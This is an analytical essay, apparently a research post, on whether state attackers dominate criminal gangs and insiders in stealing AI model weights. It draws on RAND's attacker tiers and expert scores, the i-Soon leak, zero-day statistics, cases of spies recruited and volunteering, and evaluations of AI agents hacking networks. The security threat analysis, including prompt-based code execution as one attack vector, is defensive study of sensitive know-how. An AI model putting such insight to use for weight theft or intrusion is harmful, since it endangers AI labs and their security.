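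i-Soon had trouble hiring. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), an analysis by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes low and stagnant wages and a shortage of qualified staff. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) quotes Adam Kozy, a former FBI analyst, who said that many hackers work for less than $1,000 a month, surprisingly little even in China. *Chinese hacking industry linked to the state through connections, alcohol, and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024) reports that most of the staff had vocational rather than university degrees, and that i-Soon struggled to collect its fees because clients were unhappy with the stolen data. Executives rigged bids with competitors and paid contacts for introductions. One industry insider told the reporters that the state's growing role in Chinese technology had put ideology above competence and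 that many highly skilled people were leaving.

A hundred hackers at $1,000 a month would cost $1.2 million a year, well within an OC4 operation's $10 million budget. But the hundred people in an OC4 operation are assumed to be experienced, so a count of hackers, such as the 175,000 attributed to China, can't show how many such operations a state could run.

The program also had trouble choosing targets and keeping to them. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes an employee who hacked a university that was not on the target list and a supervisor who dismissed it as an accident. BfV found a chat in which i-Soon offered clients an excerpt of data about NATO's secretary general, but the clients weren't interested. SentinelOne lists NATO among the organizations that i-Soon appears to have compromised, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported no indication that an attack on NATO had succeeded.

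American prosecutors later described the same pattern on a larger scale. In March 2025 they charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, who all remained at large. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, i-Soon sold or tried to sell data to at least 43 bureaus of China's police and intelligence ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. Sometimes an agency ordered an attack on a specific victim. In many other cases, contractors broke into whatever was vulnerable and then looked for something to sell, so much of what they stole did not interest the government. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, China's hacking market is good at producing many intrusions but rather bad at concentrating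 effort on one well-protected target, as stealing a lab's weights would require.

Defenders of the ranking can answer that i-Soon got results anyway. SentinelOne thinks it compromised at least 14 governments, and the US Department of Justice lists the Defense Intelligence Agency among the company's victims. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects the company to several hacking groups that researchers had already identified as Chinese state-sponsored. BfV notes that i-Soon could run many operations at once, though it was only a medium-sized firm in a large industry. Mei Danowski, an analyst who studied the leak, told Kang and Soo that the work was sloppy and the tools unimpressive, but that the police ministry would hire whoever got the job done.

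The prices also support the defenders. SentinelOne found that i-Soon earned $55,000 for collecting data from Vietnam's economy ministry. The analyst Dakota Cary told Dark Reading that if a ministry was so cheap, companies should wonder how little an attack on them would cost. An OC4 budget would pay for 133 inboxes at $75,000 each. Breaking into an inbox falls far short of stealing model weights, but a few well-chosen inboxes would teach an attacker a lot about who has access to the weights.

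The leak is also a biased sample. SentinelOne thinks whoever posted the files chose them to embarrass the company, and Cary told The Philadelphia Inquirer that i-Soon mostly served the police ministry. Kang and Soo note that China has world-class hackers in its military and other state institutions, and nothing comparable has leaked from those. So although the files are strong evidence that a large state can spend money on mediocre work, they are much weaker evidence about the people China would assign to a top-priority theft.

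Contractors also complicate the critics' case. A profit-seeking firm with a hundred or so employees is much like a criminal gang, and a state that can hire such firms can do what they do. This supports the claim that each tier can do whatever the tiers below it can, at least for attacks that depend on skill and labor, but it adds little support where an attack depends on having a job at the lab.

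### Who uses zero-days

If organizational problems seriously limited states, one might expect other attackers to match them in technical skill. Google's annual count of zero-days is a rough test. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could attribute 42 of the 90. The table combines Google's confirmed and likely attributions, using the breakdown in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

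| Type of actor | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated criminals | 9 | 21% |

Spyware vendors exploited more zero-days than state espionage groups for the first time since Google began counting. They still lead if only firm attributions are counted. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* gives 15 firm attributions to vendors and 12 to states, seven of them to China. The vendors sell mainly to governments, so their lead shows that a state can buy zero-day access as a finished product. For this one capability, the defenders' claim that money can replace an organization's own skill looks right.

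The criminals' nine zero-days are nearly double their total of five in 2024. A group claiming to belong to the CL0P extortion brand exploited Oracle's business software as early as August 9, 2025, weeks before a patch existed. An OC3 gang can therefore have skills that people often associate with states. This narrows the gap in skill, but the ranking still holds because states have zero-days too.

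The count is a poor measure of who is best, though. Because 48 of the 90 zero-days are unattributed, state espionage groups could have used anywhere from 15 to 63, or 17 to 70 percent. Google can also count only what somebody detected and disclosed. North Korean groups went from five zero-days in 2024 to none in 2025, and their skill is unlikely to have disappeared in a year. Western states are probably underrepresented as well. Smeets pointed out to Hear This Idea that Western security companies mostly see their own clients' networks, whereas Western governments mostly attack targets elsewhere. And if Joyce was right about persistence, a state may get into many networks without adding to the count.

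The details in Google's report weaken the organizational argument more than the totals do. Charrier and colleagues think otherwise separate Chinese espionage groups are getting better at sharing exploits. In one 2025 campaign, operators linked to China also stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days draws on industry, academia and government. One of Google's examples of Chinese zero-day use is UNC5221, which the US Department of Justice lists as another name for APT27. The department accuses APT27's members of hacking for profit and selling some of the results to the state. So the same disorderly market that produced i-Soon may also supply some of China's best intrusions.

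### Why the strongest states may escape these limits

*Is There a Cyber Arms Race?* (Lewis 2024), a review of Smeets's book, disputes the book's main claim. Lewis counts at least a dozen countries with competent cyber forces and at least seven that have used them offensively. He argues that a country can have a capability without using it. Roughly 30 countries own advanced fighter aircraft and fewer than ten have flown them in combat, but nobody concludes that the rest have no air force. Lewis thinks states may instead lack political will and a doctrine for turning cyberattacks into military advantage. Stealing model weights doesn't require such a doctrine.

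Smeets writes mostly about what he calls effect operations, which wipe data or damage equipment. They are harder than theft because they face obstacles that theft doesn't. He compares them to stealing a handbag from one particular car at two in the afternoon, which is harder than smashing the window of any parked car on a quiet street. Stealing weights falls somewhere in between. The thief needs a particular company's file but usually doesn't need it on a particular day, and can try another route if one isn't working. Intelligence services, which do most of this stealing, also practice in peacetime. The Dutch cyber command's inactivity is therefore weak evidence about Dutch espionage, and even weaker evidence about Chinese espionage.

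The tier definitions also support defenders of the single scale. RAND assumes that an OC4 operation begins with experienced staff and state infrastructure, so Smeets's obstacles determine which states can reach that starting point. The few states that have reached it have already completed the year of training and paid for the billion-dollar range. The obstacles still matter to a lab that worries equally about every hostile government, because Smeets thinks some ransomware gangs have more money and people than many states.

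Smeets may still be right about how slowly money becomes capability. He has never had a security clearance, and he acknowledges that former officials sometimes tell him his conclusions would change if he knew what they had planned. But people with clearance also disagree about how well cyber operations work. Ash Carter, who was US defense secretary during the campaign against the Islamic State, thought the military's cyber options were few and often ineffective, while some generals thought the operations had worked very well. Smeets suspects that people who run cyber units have a reason to rate them highly.

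The organizational argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a state can obtain any capability whenever it wants one, but weaker reason to doubt that the leading states rank above criminal gangs. Gangs also have to hire, train and coordinate people, usually with less money. Lewis thinks non-state actors are better than states at finding vulnerabilities, but he adds that lacking a zero-day might not even delay a determined state. The insider is the lesser attacker who avoids these problems, because an insider can copy a file without recruiters, lawyers or a cyber range.

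### Cheap skill from AI agents

AI agents have recently made technical skill much cheaper. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave Claude Code a set of hacking exercises that people had struggled with even when they had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest of which cost about $50, although its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave it a head start. States may keep a lead at the very top, since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*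 found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges in finding zero-days on real systems. Below that level, skill is becoming a weaker reason to rank states above gangs, and more of a state's advantage rests on things an agent can't supply, such as officers who can befriend an engineer in person. Insiders may gain the most, because a researcher who has access to the weights but little hacking skill can now pay for an agent that has it. Even a state with all the skill it needs still has to find such a researcher.

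## What experts' feasibility scores show about dominance

The two arguments have different implications for particular attacks. If resources supply every other capability, a state operation should be at least as likely as a gang or an insider to succeed at each of the 38 attack vectors, including bribery. If organization and caution hold states back, some lesser attacker should do better on at least one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that defines the tiers, gives expert estimates for every vector at every tier, 190 scores in all. No vector's score falls from one tier to the next. This pattern isn't evidence for the ranking, because under RAND's definitions no score could have fallen, whatever the experts thought of states.

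### How the experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were national security officials, six came from the information security industry, and eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies. Ten were other senior staff at those companies or independent experts who had once worked at one. Only two specialized in insider threats.

The experts estimated the chance that a single operation from each tier would succeed at each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The experts assumed the target was an average technology company at SL1, with only the security measures that are available everywhere. If an attack had to overcome a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had that defense too.

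An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. OC5's score of 5 for social engineering therefore means that tricking an employee would very probably help the attackers, though they might still fail to get the weights. Each score also describes a single operation, so two tiers with the same score can pose very different threats over a year if attackers in one tier try more often. At a 30 percent chance each, five independent operations would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

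The researchers first collected estimates, then showed the experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score may therefore have gone unchallenged because everyone accepted it or because few people examined it. Because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" rather than averages.

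RAND also disregarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker couldn't do something several of them had already done. This is sensible, but it probably raises scores more often than it lowers them, because a few known successes can refute the claim that an attack is infeasible, while hardly any public evidence could refute the claim that a secret service finds it easy.

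### Where more resources help

The table below shows how many of the 38 vectors received each score. The averages are rough, since each score covers a range of 20 percentage points.

| Tier | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| OC2 | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| OC3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 2.7 |
| OC4 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 3.4 |
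| OC5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 4.2 |

The average score rises most between OC2 and OC3, which are both below the level of states. The rise comes partly from OC3's larger budget and partly from the addition of insiders, who have access that no OC2 attacker has.

RAND treats an attack as feasible if it scores above 1. By that test, 10 attacks are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. OC5 has 100 times OC4's budget but only one more feasible attack, a military takeover of the facility. Otherwise, the extra money raises the chance of success for attacks that OC4 could already attempt. Nevo and colleagues write that eight attacks are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for states. Their table has nine, unless one excludes the military takeover, which still scores 1 at OC4.

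OC3 and OC4 have the same score on 14 of the 38 vectors, and OC4 and OC5 also have the same score on 14. All three tiers tie on five vectors: social engineering, expanding access that the attacker already has, exploiting incorrect configurations, running code through a prompt to an AI model, and leaving infected portable devices where employees will find them.

We can learn little from some of these ties. Nine of the 14 ties between OC4 and OC5 are at the top score, so a better attacker could not have scored higher. The imagined victim is also only an SL1 company. A difference between two state operations that doesn't matter there might matter a lot at a well-defended lab.

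The other five ties between OC4 and OC5 are more informative. Exploiting incorrect configurations, for example, scores 3 for OC3, OC4 and OC5, probably because the attack works only if the company has made a mistake, and a budget of a billion dollars can't cause one. Intentional backdoors in access control systems score only 2 for both OC4 and OC5, which is surprisingly low given the Defense Science Board's view that planting flaws in products distinguishes the strongest states. But the experts gave both tiers a 5 for compromising the equipment and services a company uses, so they did think states could reach a target through its suppliers.

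Three vectors score 1 up to OC3, 3 at OC4, and 5 at OC5: evading physical access controls, placing a job candidate, and gaining leverage over the whole organization. More resources help with these vectors both from OC3 to OC4 and from OC4 to OC5. Two of them belong to human intelligence, the category that matters most to the dispute over insiders.

| Human intelligence attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
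|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting help from an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaining leverage over the whole organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Obtaining access with the organization's approval | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

To place a candidate, a state trains its own agent and helps that person get hired for a sensitive job. In an organizational leverage attack, a state might make an innocent-looking investment or grant and later use it to demand access. Both take preparation that a gang rarely has the resources for, which explains the low scores below OC4. Bribery and extortion show no visible gain between OC3 and OC4, even though an OC4 attacker has ten times the budget and all the advantages of a state.

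All five attacks reach the top score at OC5, meaning the experts thought a top-priority operation against an ordinary company would very probably succeed with any of them. This gives defenders of the ranking some support, but OC5 operations are the rarest and most expensive kind. A standard OC4 operation scores only 3, or roughly even odds, on three of the five attacks. The scores therefore support the claim that a state can get inside help when it makes a target a top priority, but not that it can do so whenever it likes.

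### Why no score could fall

If pₐ(v) is the chance that attacker a succeeds at attack v, RAND's score for tier k is based on the highest such chance in the tier:

Sₖ(v) = max pₐ(v), over all attackers a in tier k

The tiers are also cumulative, and the highest value in a set can't be lower than the highest value in any set it contains. So Sₖ₊₁(v) ≥ Sₖ(v) for every attack, and this would hold even if every real state were very bad at recruiting insiders.

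In an invented example, attackers try to copy the weights through an employee's account. A disgruntled researcher has a 70 percent chance of success, a gang has 10 percent, and a state operation that starts without a recruit has 30 percent. OC3 scores 4 because the researcher is its best attacker. OC4 includes the researcher's capacity by definition, so it also scores 4. The table would show a tie, although the state operation's chance of success is 40 percentage points lower than the researcher's.

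The definition can raise OC4's score to match OC3's, but not to exceed it. The 24 rows in which OC4 scores higher are therefore evidence for the ranking, because the experts must have thought that some state operation would do better than any gang or insider. One of these rows is the armed break-in, which scores 1 for OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. The experts scored OC4 above OC3 here even though OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organizations, and even though a critic might expect a reckless gang to try a break-in that a cautious state would avoid.

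A reversal between OC3 and OC4 is therefore most likely to be found among the 14 ties. Two of them are at the top score and one, the military takeover, is at the bottom, so these three leave little room for a large reversal. The remaining 11 include bribery, extortion, direct physical access to sensitive systems, incorrect configurations and the placement of portable devices. An employee with a badge has an obvious advantage in several of these. But Nevo and colleagues treat insiders as a threat that runs through many categories, so none of the 38 rows is specifically for an employee acting alone who copies the file using access the company has granted. An insider's advantage over a state should be greatest in that attack.

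The experts may have ignored the definition and judged state operations on their own merits. In that case, the fact that no scores fall would be some evidence that the tiers nest. But scores this coarse could still hide a moderate reversal. If a gang had a 79 percent chance of bribing someone and a state had a 61 percent chance, both would score 4.

### The composite attacker in OC3

Taking the best attacker for each row also means that the OC3 column doesn't describe any one attacker. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days, which presumably reflects a skilled gang, and 3 for direct physical access, which may reflect an employee. The gang wouldn't have an employee's badge, and a researcher on staff may never have exploited a zero-day. The average of 2.7 is therefore probably too high for any single OC3 attacker.

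This composite is harder to outscore than any of the attackers it combines, which makes the 24 rows where OC4 scores higher more impressive. But RAND also scored the state tiers as composites. One country's service may be the best at tapping cables and another's the best at placing job candidates, and OC4's scores reflect both. Even where OC4 scores higher than OC3, a lab can't conclude that the particular state it fears would outperform an insider.

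### Willingness and disagreement

Each score in the table is a single estimate that combines the attacker's willingness, its ability, and the chance that the weakness exists at the target. OC4's score of 2 for an armed break-in could mean that a state would succeed in 90 percent of attempts but, out of caution, would go ahead in only a third of cases, for a combined chance of 30 percent. It could also mean that a state would always go ahead but would succeed only 30 percent of the time. The score therefore doesn't show whether caution or ability limits the state, which is what the two sides disagree about.

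The experts also disagreed most about the kinds of attack for which a single scale is most disputed. RAND reports that their opinions varied relatively little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains, and unusual ways into data or networks. Those four categories contain 18 of the 38 vectors. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the five AI-specific vectors. Across all the vectors, they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

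A single number can hide this disagreement. Suppose every expert puts OC3's chance of bribing an employee at 70 percent, while half put OC4's at 90 percent and the other half at 50 percent. The midpoint for OC4 is also 70 percent, so the table gives both tiers a score of 4, even though half the experts believe that OC3, the lesser attacker, is better at bribery.

The scores are also RAND's estimates of what was feasible in 2024. RAND noted that seven vectors, including social engineering and password cracking, could change very rapidly. AI agents have since made hacking skill much easier to obtain, so the scores for OC1 and OC2 are probably too low for many digital attacks. Correcting them would narrow the gap between weak and strong attackers for those attacks, but would barely change the scores for candidate placement or organizational leverage.

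### The 2026 ratings for research ideas

In RAND's later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked similar questions about algorithmic insights, the research ideas and methods behind AI models. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. Three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence attacks. The study covers 44 vectors, six of them new, such as the risk from former employees and the use of friendly conversation to draw out secrets.

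The experts considered several attacks feasible even for OC1: exploiting exposed credentials, misconfigurations and former employees, social engineering, and compromising software that the company depends on. According to the study, these attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's human and process failures rather than the attacker's sophistication. The experts also rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every tier. In 2024, all five human intelligence vectors had scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2.

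Much of the difference probably comes from what the attacker is trying to steal. A researcher can give away an idea in a short conversation, but not a file of several terabytes. The ranking still holds, since a state can also start a conversation at a conference. But an attacker's resources are a poor guide to who will succeed when success depends mostly on the defender's own mistake. Resources matter more for tampering with hardware before delivery, which the experts thought much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence.

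The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable. According to the 2026 study's methods chapter, experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A later chapter, however, describes the experts as rating attacks from 1 to 5. If the answers were yes or no, a high score measures agreement that an attack is feasible rather than its chance of success. Suppose every expert thinks an attack has a 30 percent chance of success and considers that enough to call it feasible. The attack would score 5 by this method but 2 by the 2024 method.

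Readers can't check the new ratings for reversals either. The study refers them to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing research into separate compartments, and the list of tables doesn't include one for scores. The ratings from the workshop were also 14 months old when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published them in July 2026.

### A survey that could find a reversal

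A better survey could borrow several methods from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which studies how much AI helps attackers. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the risks in one scenario, discussed disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. They gave confidence intervals as well as single numbers. The study specifies the attacker, the target and the method of attack separately, and it makes separate estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm.

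Murray and colleagues weren't testing RAND's ranking, and their scenarios can't test it because each level of attacker has a different kind of target. An OC3 gang attacks a business with ransomware, an OC4 group sabotages infrastructure, and an OC5 operation spies on a government or defense target. Some pairs of scenarios keep the attacker the same and change the size of the target. A survey could find a reversal in the ranking only if it kept the target the same and changed the attacker.

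Experts could assess four attackers described without their tiers: a ten-person gang, a senior researcher acting alone, a state team of 100 with $10 million and one year, and a state team of 1,000 with $1 billion and several years. Neither state team would begin with an insider. If a team needed one, the estimate would include its chance of finding and recruiting that person in time. The experts would assess all four against the same lab, then repeat the exercise for a lab with stronger defenses to see whether the order changes.

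For each attack, the experts would give percentages instead of scores from 1 to 5, estimating how likely the attacker is to try it and how likely the attacker is to succeed after trying. They would also estimate each attacker's chance of stealing the weights by any route, because an insider who is worse at most attacks may need only one of them. The list of attacks would have to include copying the weights file with access the company has granted.

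The organizers should keep each expert's answers separate and count how many rank a lesser attacker above a state on the same attack. They should use the answers experts gave before the discussion, because answers given afterward are no longer independent. They also need a strict threshold for calling a row a reversal, because 38 rows give many chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 experts were equally likely to favor either attacker, the chance of at least 15 favoring the lesser one on a given row would be about 2.1 percent, so luck alone would produce an average of about 0.8 apparent reversals across the 38 rows. Requiring at least 17 of the 20 to agree would reduce that to about 0.05.

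The result might differ between the two state teams. If 17 experts ranked the researcher (OC3) above the $10 million team (OC4) at copying the weights, but most ranked the $1 billion team (OC5) above the researcher, they would be rejecting RAND's order for the first pair and accepting it for the second.

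## Whether states can obtain insiders when they want them

An OC4 team could match a researcher who copies the weights if it could count on recruiting one. Defenders of the ranking say that a large state can do this at will, not just occasionally. That requires the state to start the process itself instead of waiting for someone to come forward, to reach a person with good enough access, and to succeed within a year for an OC4 operation or within several years for an OC5 one.

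Insiders come to work for a state by four main routes.

| Route | Who starts it | Who chooses the insider | What usually takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | The insider | The insider | Waiting for someone to appear |
| Recruited employee | The state or its go-between | The state, from the people it can meet | Winning the person's trust |
| Coerced employee | The state | The state, from the people it can threaten | Finding a hold over someone |
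| Planted agent | The state | The state picks the agent, the employer picks the job | Getting hired, then getting access |

A state that depends on volunteers can't get insiders whenever it wants them, however good those volunteers are. It can only make volunteering easier and respond well when someone comes forward. Some insiders don't go to a state at all, and a public leak gives a gang the same file it gives a state. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

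Insiders who can copy a model's weights are harder to reach than those with access to most other company secrets. RAND points out that far fewer people need to read a model's weights than need to know its architecture, and that a lab can let most staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying. A state may therefore need to recruit one of a small group of people, and recruiting anyone else at the lab would only be a first step.

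### Soviet sources in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, was about as important a target as a state has ever had. The Soviet Union obtained several sources inside it in different ways.

Two physicists who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and communist, offered his help to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while he was working on Britain's bomb research. The British later sent him to America, and he reached Los Alamos in 1944. Theodore Hall, who was about 19, looked for a Soviet contact while on leave in New York in October 1944. Both men knew a great deal about the design of the plutonium bomb.

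David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, was recruited through his wife by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who already ran a group of sources for the Soviets. Greenglass had much less technical knowledge than Fuchs or Hall. George Koval was closer to a planted agent. Soviet military intelligence trained him and sent him to the United States in 1940, but the US Army drafted him and happened to assign him to Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium.

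At least one attempt to recruit a senior insider failed. In the winter of 1942–43, a go-between asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, whether he would share information. He refused, but took months to tell security officers.

The Soviet Union therefore did get insiders in its highest-priority target, but its best-placed sources volunteered. Its resources still mattered, because it had officers and couriers who could handle a volunteer safely, and an international communist movement that gave people like Fuchs both a reason to help and a way to make contact. A criminal gang had nothing comparable. Even with these resources, Soviet officers could not have counted on recruiting a physicist with Fuchs's knowledge within a year.

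The evidence for these cases comes from confessions, decrypted cables and archives, which don't fully list the people whom Soviet officers approached without success. They may also omit some successes. Historians didn't publicly identify another Los Alamos source, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

### How many requests the Soviet Union met

Records of a later Soviet program come closer to a count of attempts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, collected requests for Western equipment and documents from 12 industries. The VPK approved the requests and assigned them to the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), and other agencies. Each request specified an item and a maximum price, and some specified the company or even the person who had the item.

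In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requests a year. The collectors met about a third of them, wholly or partly, and the rest stayed on the list. From 1976 to 1980 they fully met more than 3,500 requests in total. The Soviet intelligence services and their East European allies accounted for 60 to 70 percent of those, and for about 90 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets considered most significant.

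This record supports defenders of the ranking. A state program could start with a list of what it wanted and get a large part of it, and its spies were especially useful for the most valuable items. If the collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year, and every request was equally difficult, the share met after n years would be 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, or 33 percent after one year, 70 percent after three and 87 percent after five. The real figures for later years were probably lower, because the collectors would have met the easy requests first.

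On the same numbers, a request had only about a one in three chance of success within a year, the time RAND allows an OC4 operation. But the average request was a fairly small operation. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, worth roughly $1.4 billion in 1980. Divided among 3,500 requests, that is about $400,000 each, less than half of an OC3 budget. This leaves out the salaries of the intelligence officers, and the KGB's science and technology directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad.

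A request is also not the same as an attempt to recruit an insider. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the program acquired each year were unclassified. Collectors found useful material in public databases and at scientific conferences, and the trade ministry bought equipment through its own channels. Some requests might need no agent, and one well-placed agent might meet dozens of others. So the one-third figure could be far too high or too low as an estimate of how often the Soviets could recruit someone at a particular company.

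The paper does name some agents. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for the Polish service from 1978 to 1981 and, by the Pentagon's account, advanced Soviet technology by about five years. James Harper, an American engineer, sold the Poles dozens of documents on missile defense that he got through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access at a contractor. Harper's case suggests that the pool of useful recruits may include people whose partners have access. It also shows that success can depend heavily on a relationship that no intelligence officer created.

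The Pentagon had a reason to make the program look formidable, because it wanted tighter export controls. But the statistics came from Soviet officials, who had their own reasons to exaggerate. The paper notes that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings they claimed.

### Americans who spied

The best data on how insiders begin spying come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyzed 209 American citizens who had committed espionage or closely related offenses. Researchers used public sources to code each case, including whether the person volunteered and, if not, who recruited them. Most had been convicted, but the database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial. Herbig grouped the cases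 by the year the person started spying.

| How they began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |

The table omits two people because nobody knows how they began. Of the other 207 people, 120 (58 percent) volunteered, and foreign intelligence services directly recruited 57 (28 percent). Volunteers were the majority in every period.

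This supports the critics, since most known American spies volunteered. But the table probably overstates the share of volunteers, because volunteering carries a high risk of getting caught. Volunteers most often contacted a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the entrances and tries to tap the phones of the embassies they are most likely to approach. If, hypothetically, the authorities caught half of all volunteers but only a quarter of all recruits, the 120 known volunteers would represent 240 in total and the 87 known recruits 348, so volunteers would make up only 41 percent of all spies. The 1990–2015 group also includes people who leaked secrets to the press or the public, and their cases are weak evidence of how states obtain agents.

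Some friends and relatives were probably acting for a state as well. One of Herbig's case studies concerns Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in Louisiana who worked for a Chinese intelligence contact. In the late 1990s Kuo met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at a country club, and began paying him $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper on Asian affairs. In 2001 Fondren took a job with the US Pacific Command's office in Washington and regained his top secret clearance. After that, some of his papers contained classified information. China had found Fondren when he lacked this access, and it waited about four years for him to get it through a job it had not arranged.

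Kuo recruited his other source more quickly. He met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, in 2006, paid for his trips to Las Vegas, and let him believe that his information was going to Taiwan. Within two years Bergersen had passed on secret material. A recruiter who lies about which country he works for can win over someone who would never knowingly help it.

Coercion is rare in the data. It was the only or main motive for five of the 209, all of whom began before 1980, and one motive among others for at most six more. RAND's experts nevertheless scored extortion and bribery equally at every tier. They could be right if successful blackmail is unusually hard to detect, or if states mostly threaten people who are not American citizens and so fall outside the database. Coercion may also be rare because frightened people tend to go to the police. The PERSEREC data aren't enough to tell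 these explanations apart, but they give no reason to think that coercion makes up for a shortage of willing recruits.

Herbig's figures suggest that money is not a state's main advantage in recruiting insiders. The amount received is known for 172 spies. Of these, 94 received nothing, about half of them because the authorities stopped them before they had passed anything on. Only 18 received $100,000 or more. An OC3 gang with a $1 million budget could have afforded nearly all of them. An AI researcher with a large salary and stock may cost much more, so a state's larger budget could matter more at a lab than it did in government offices.

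People may betray an employer out of attachment to another country or cause, but few feel that way about a criminal gang. Among those who started spying after 1990, divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 24 of 67, and money for 25. This is a good reason to rank states above gangs at recruitment, though the advantage depends on who works at the target.

### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

In the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the state started the recruitment. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit decision that upheld his conviction, describes a campaign from 2013 to 2018 to get aviation secrets from foreign companies. Xu posed as an official of a provincial science association and invited experts, usually people with connections to China, to lecture there with their travel paid. Before each visit he discussed the desired technology with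 Chinese engineers, who met the guest and afterwards assessed what they had learned.

In March 2017 someone from a university in Nanjing contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, through LinkedIn. Zheng specialized in the company's composite fan blades, which no competitor had managed to copy. He agreed, without telling GE, to give a talk during a family visit to China. Before leaving, he downloaded five proprietary training files onto his own computer without permission. In China he met Xu, who used an alias, and received $3,500.

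The FBI looked into the trip and interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. At the FBI's direction, he told Xu that he wanted to do another exchange but that GE was sending him to Europe. Xu asked him to bring his work computer and copy its files onto a portable drive. In April 2018 Xu went to Belgium to meet Zheng, carrying $7,000 in cash and blank memory cards, and was arrested by Belgian police.

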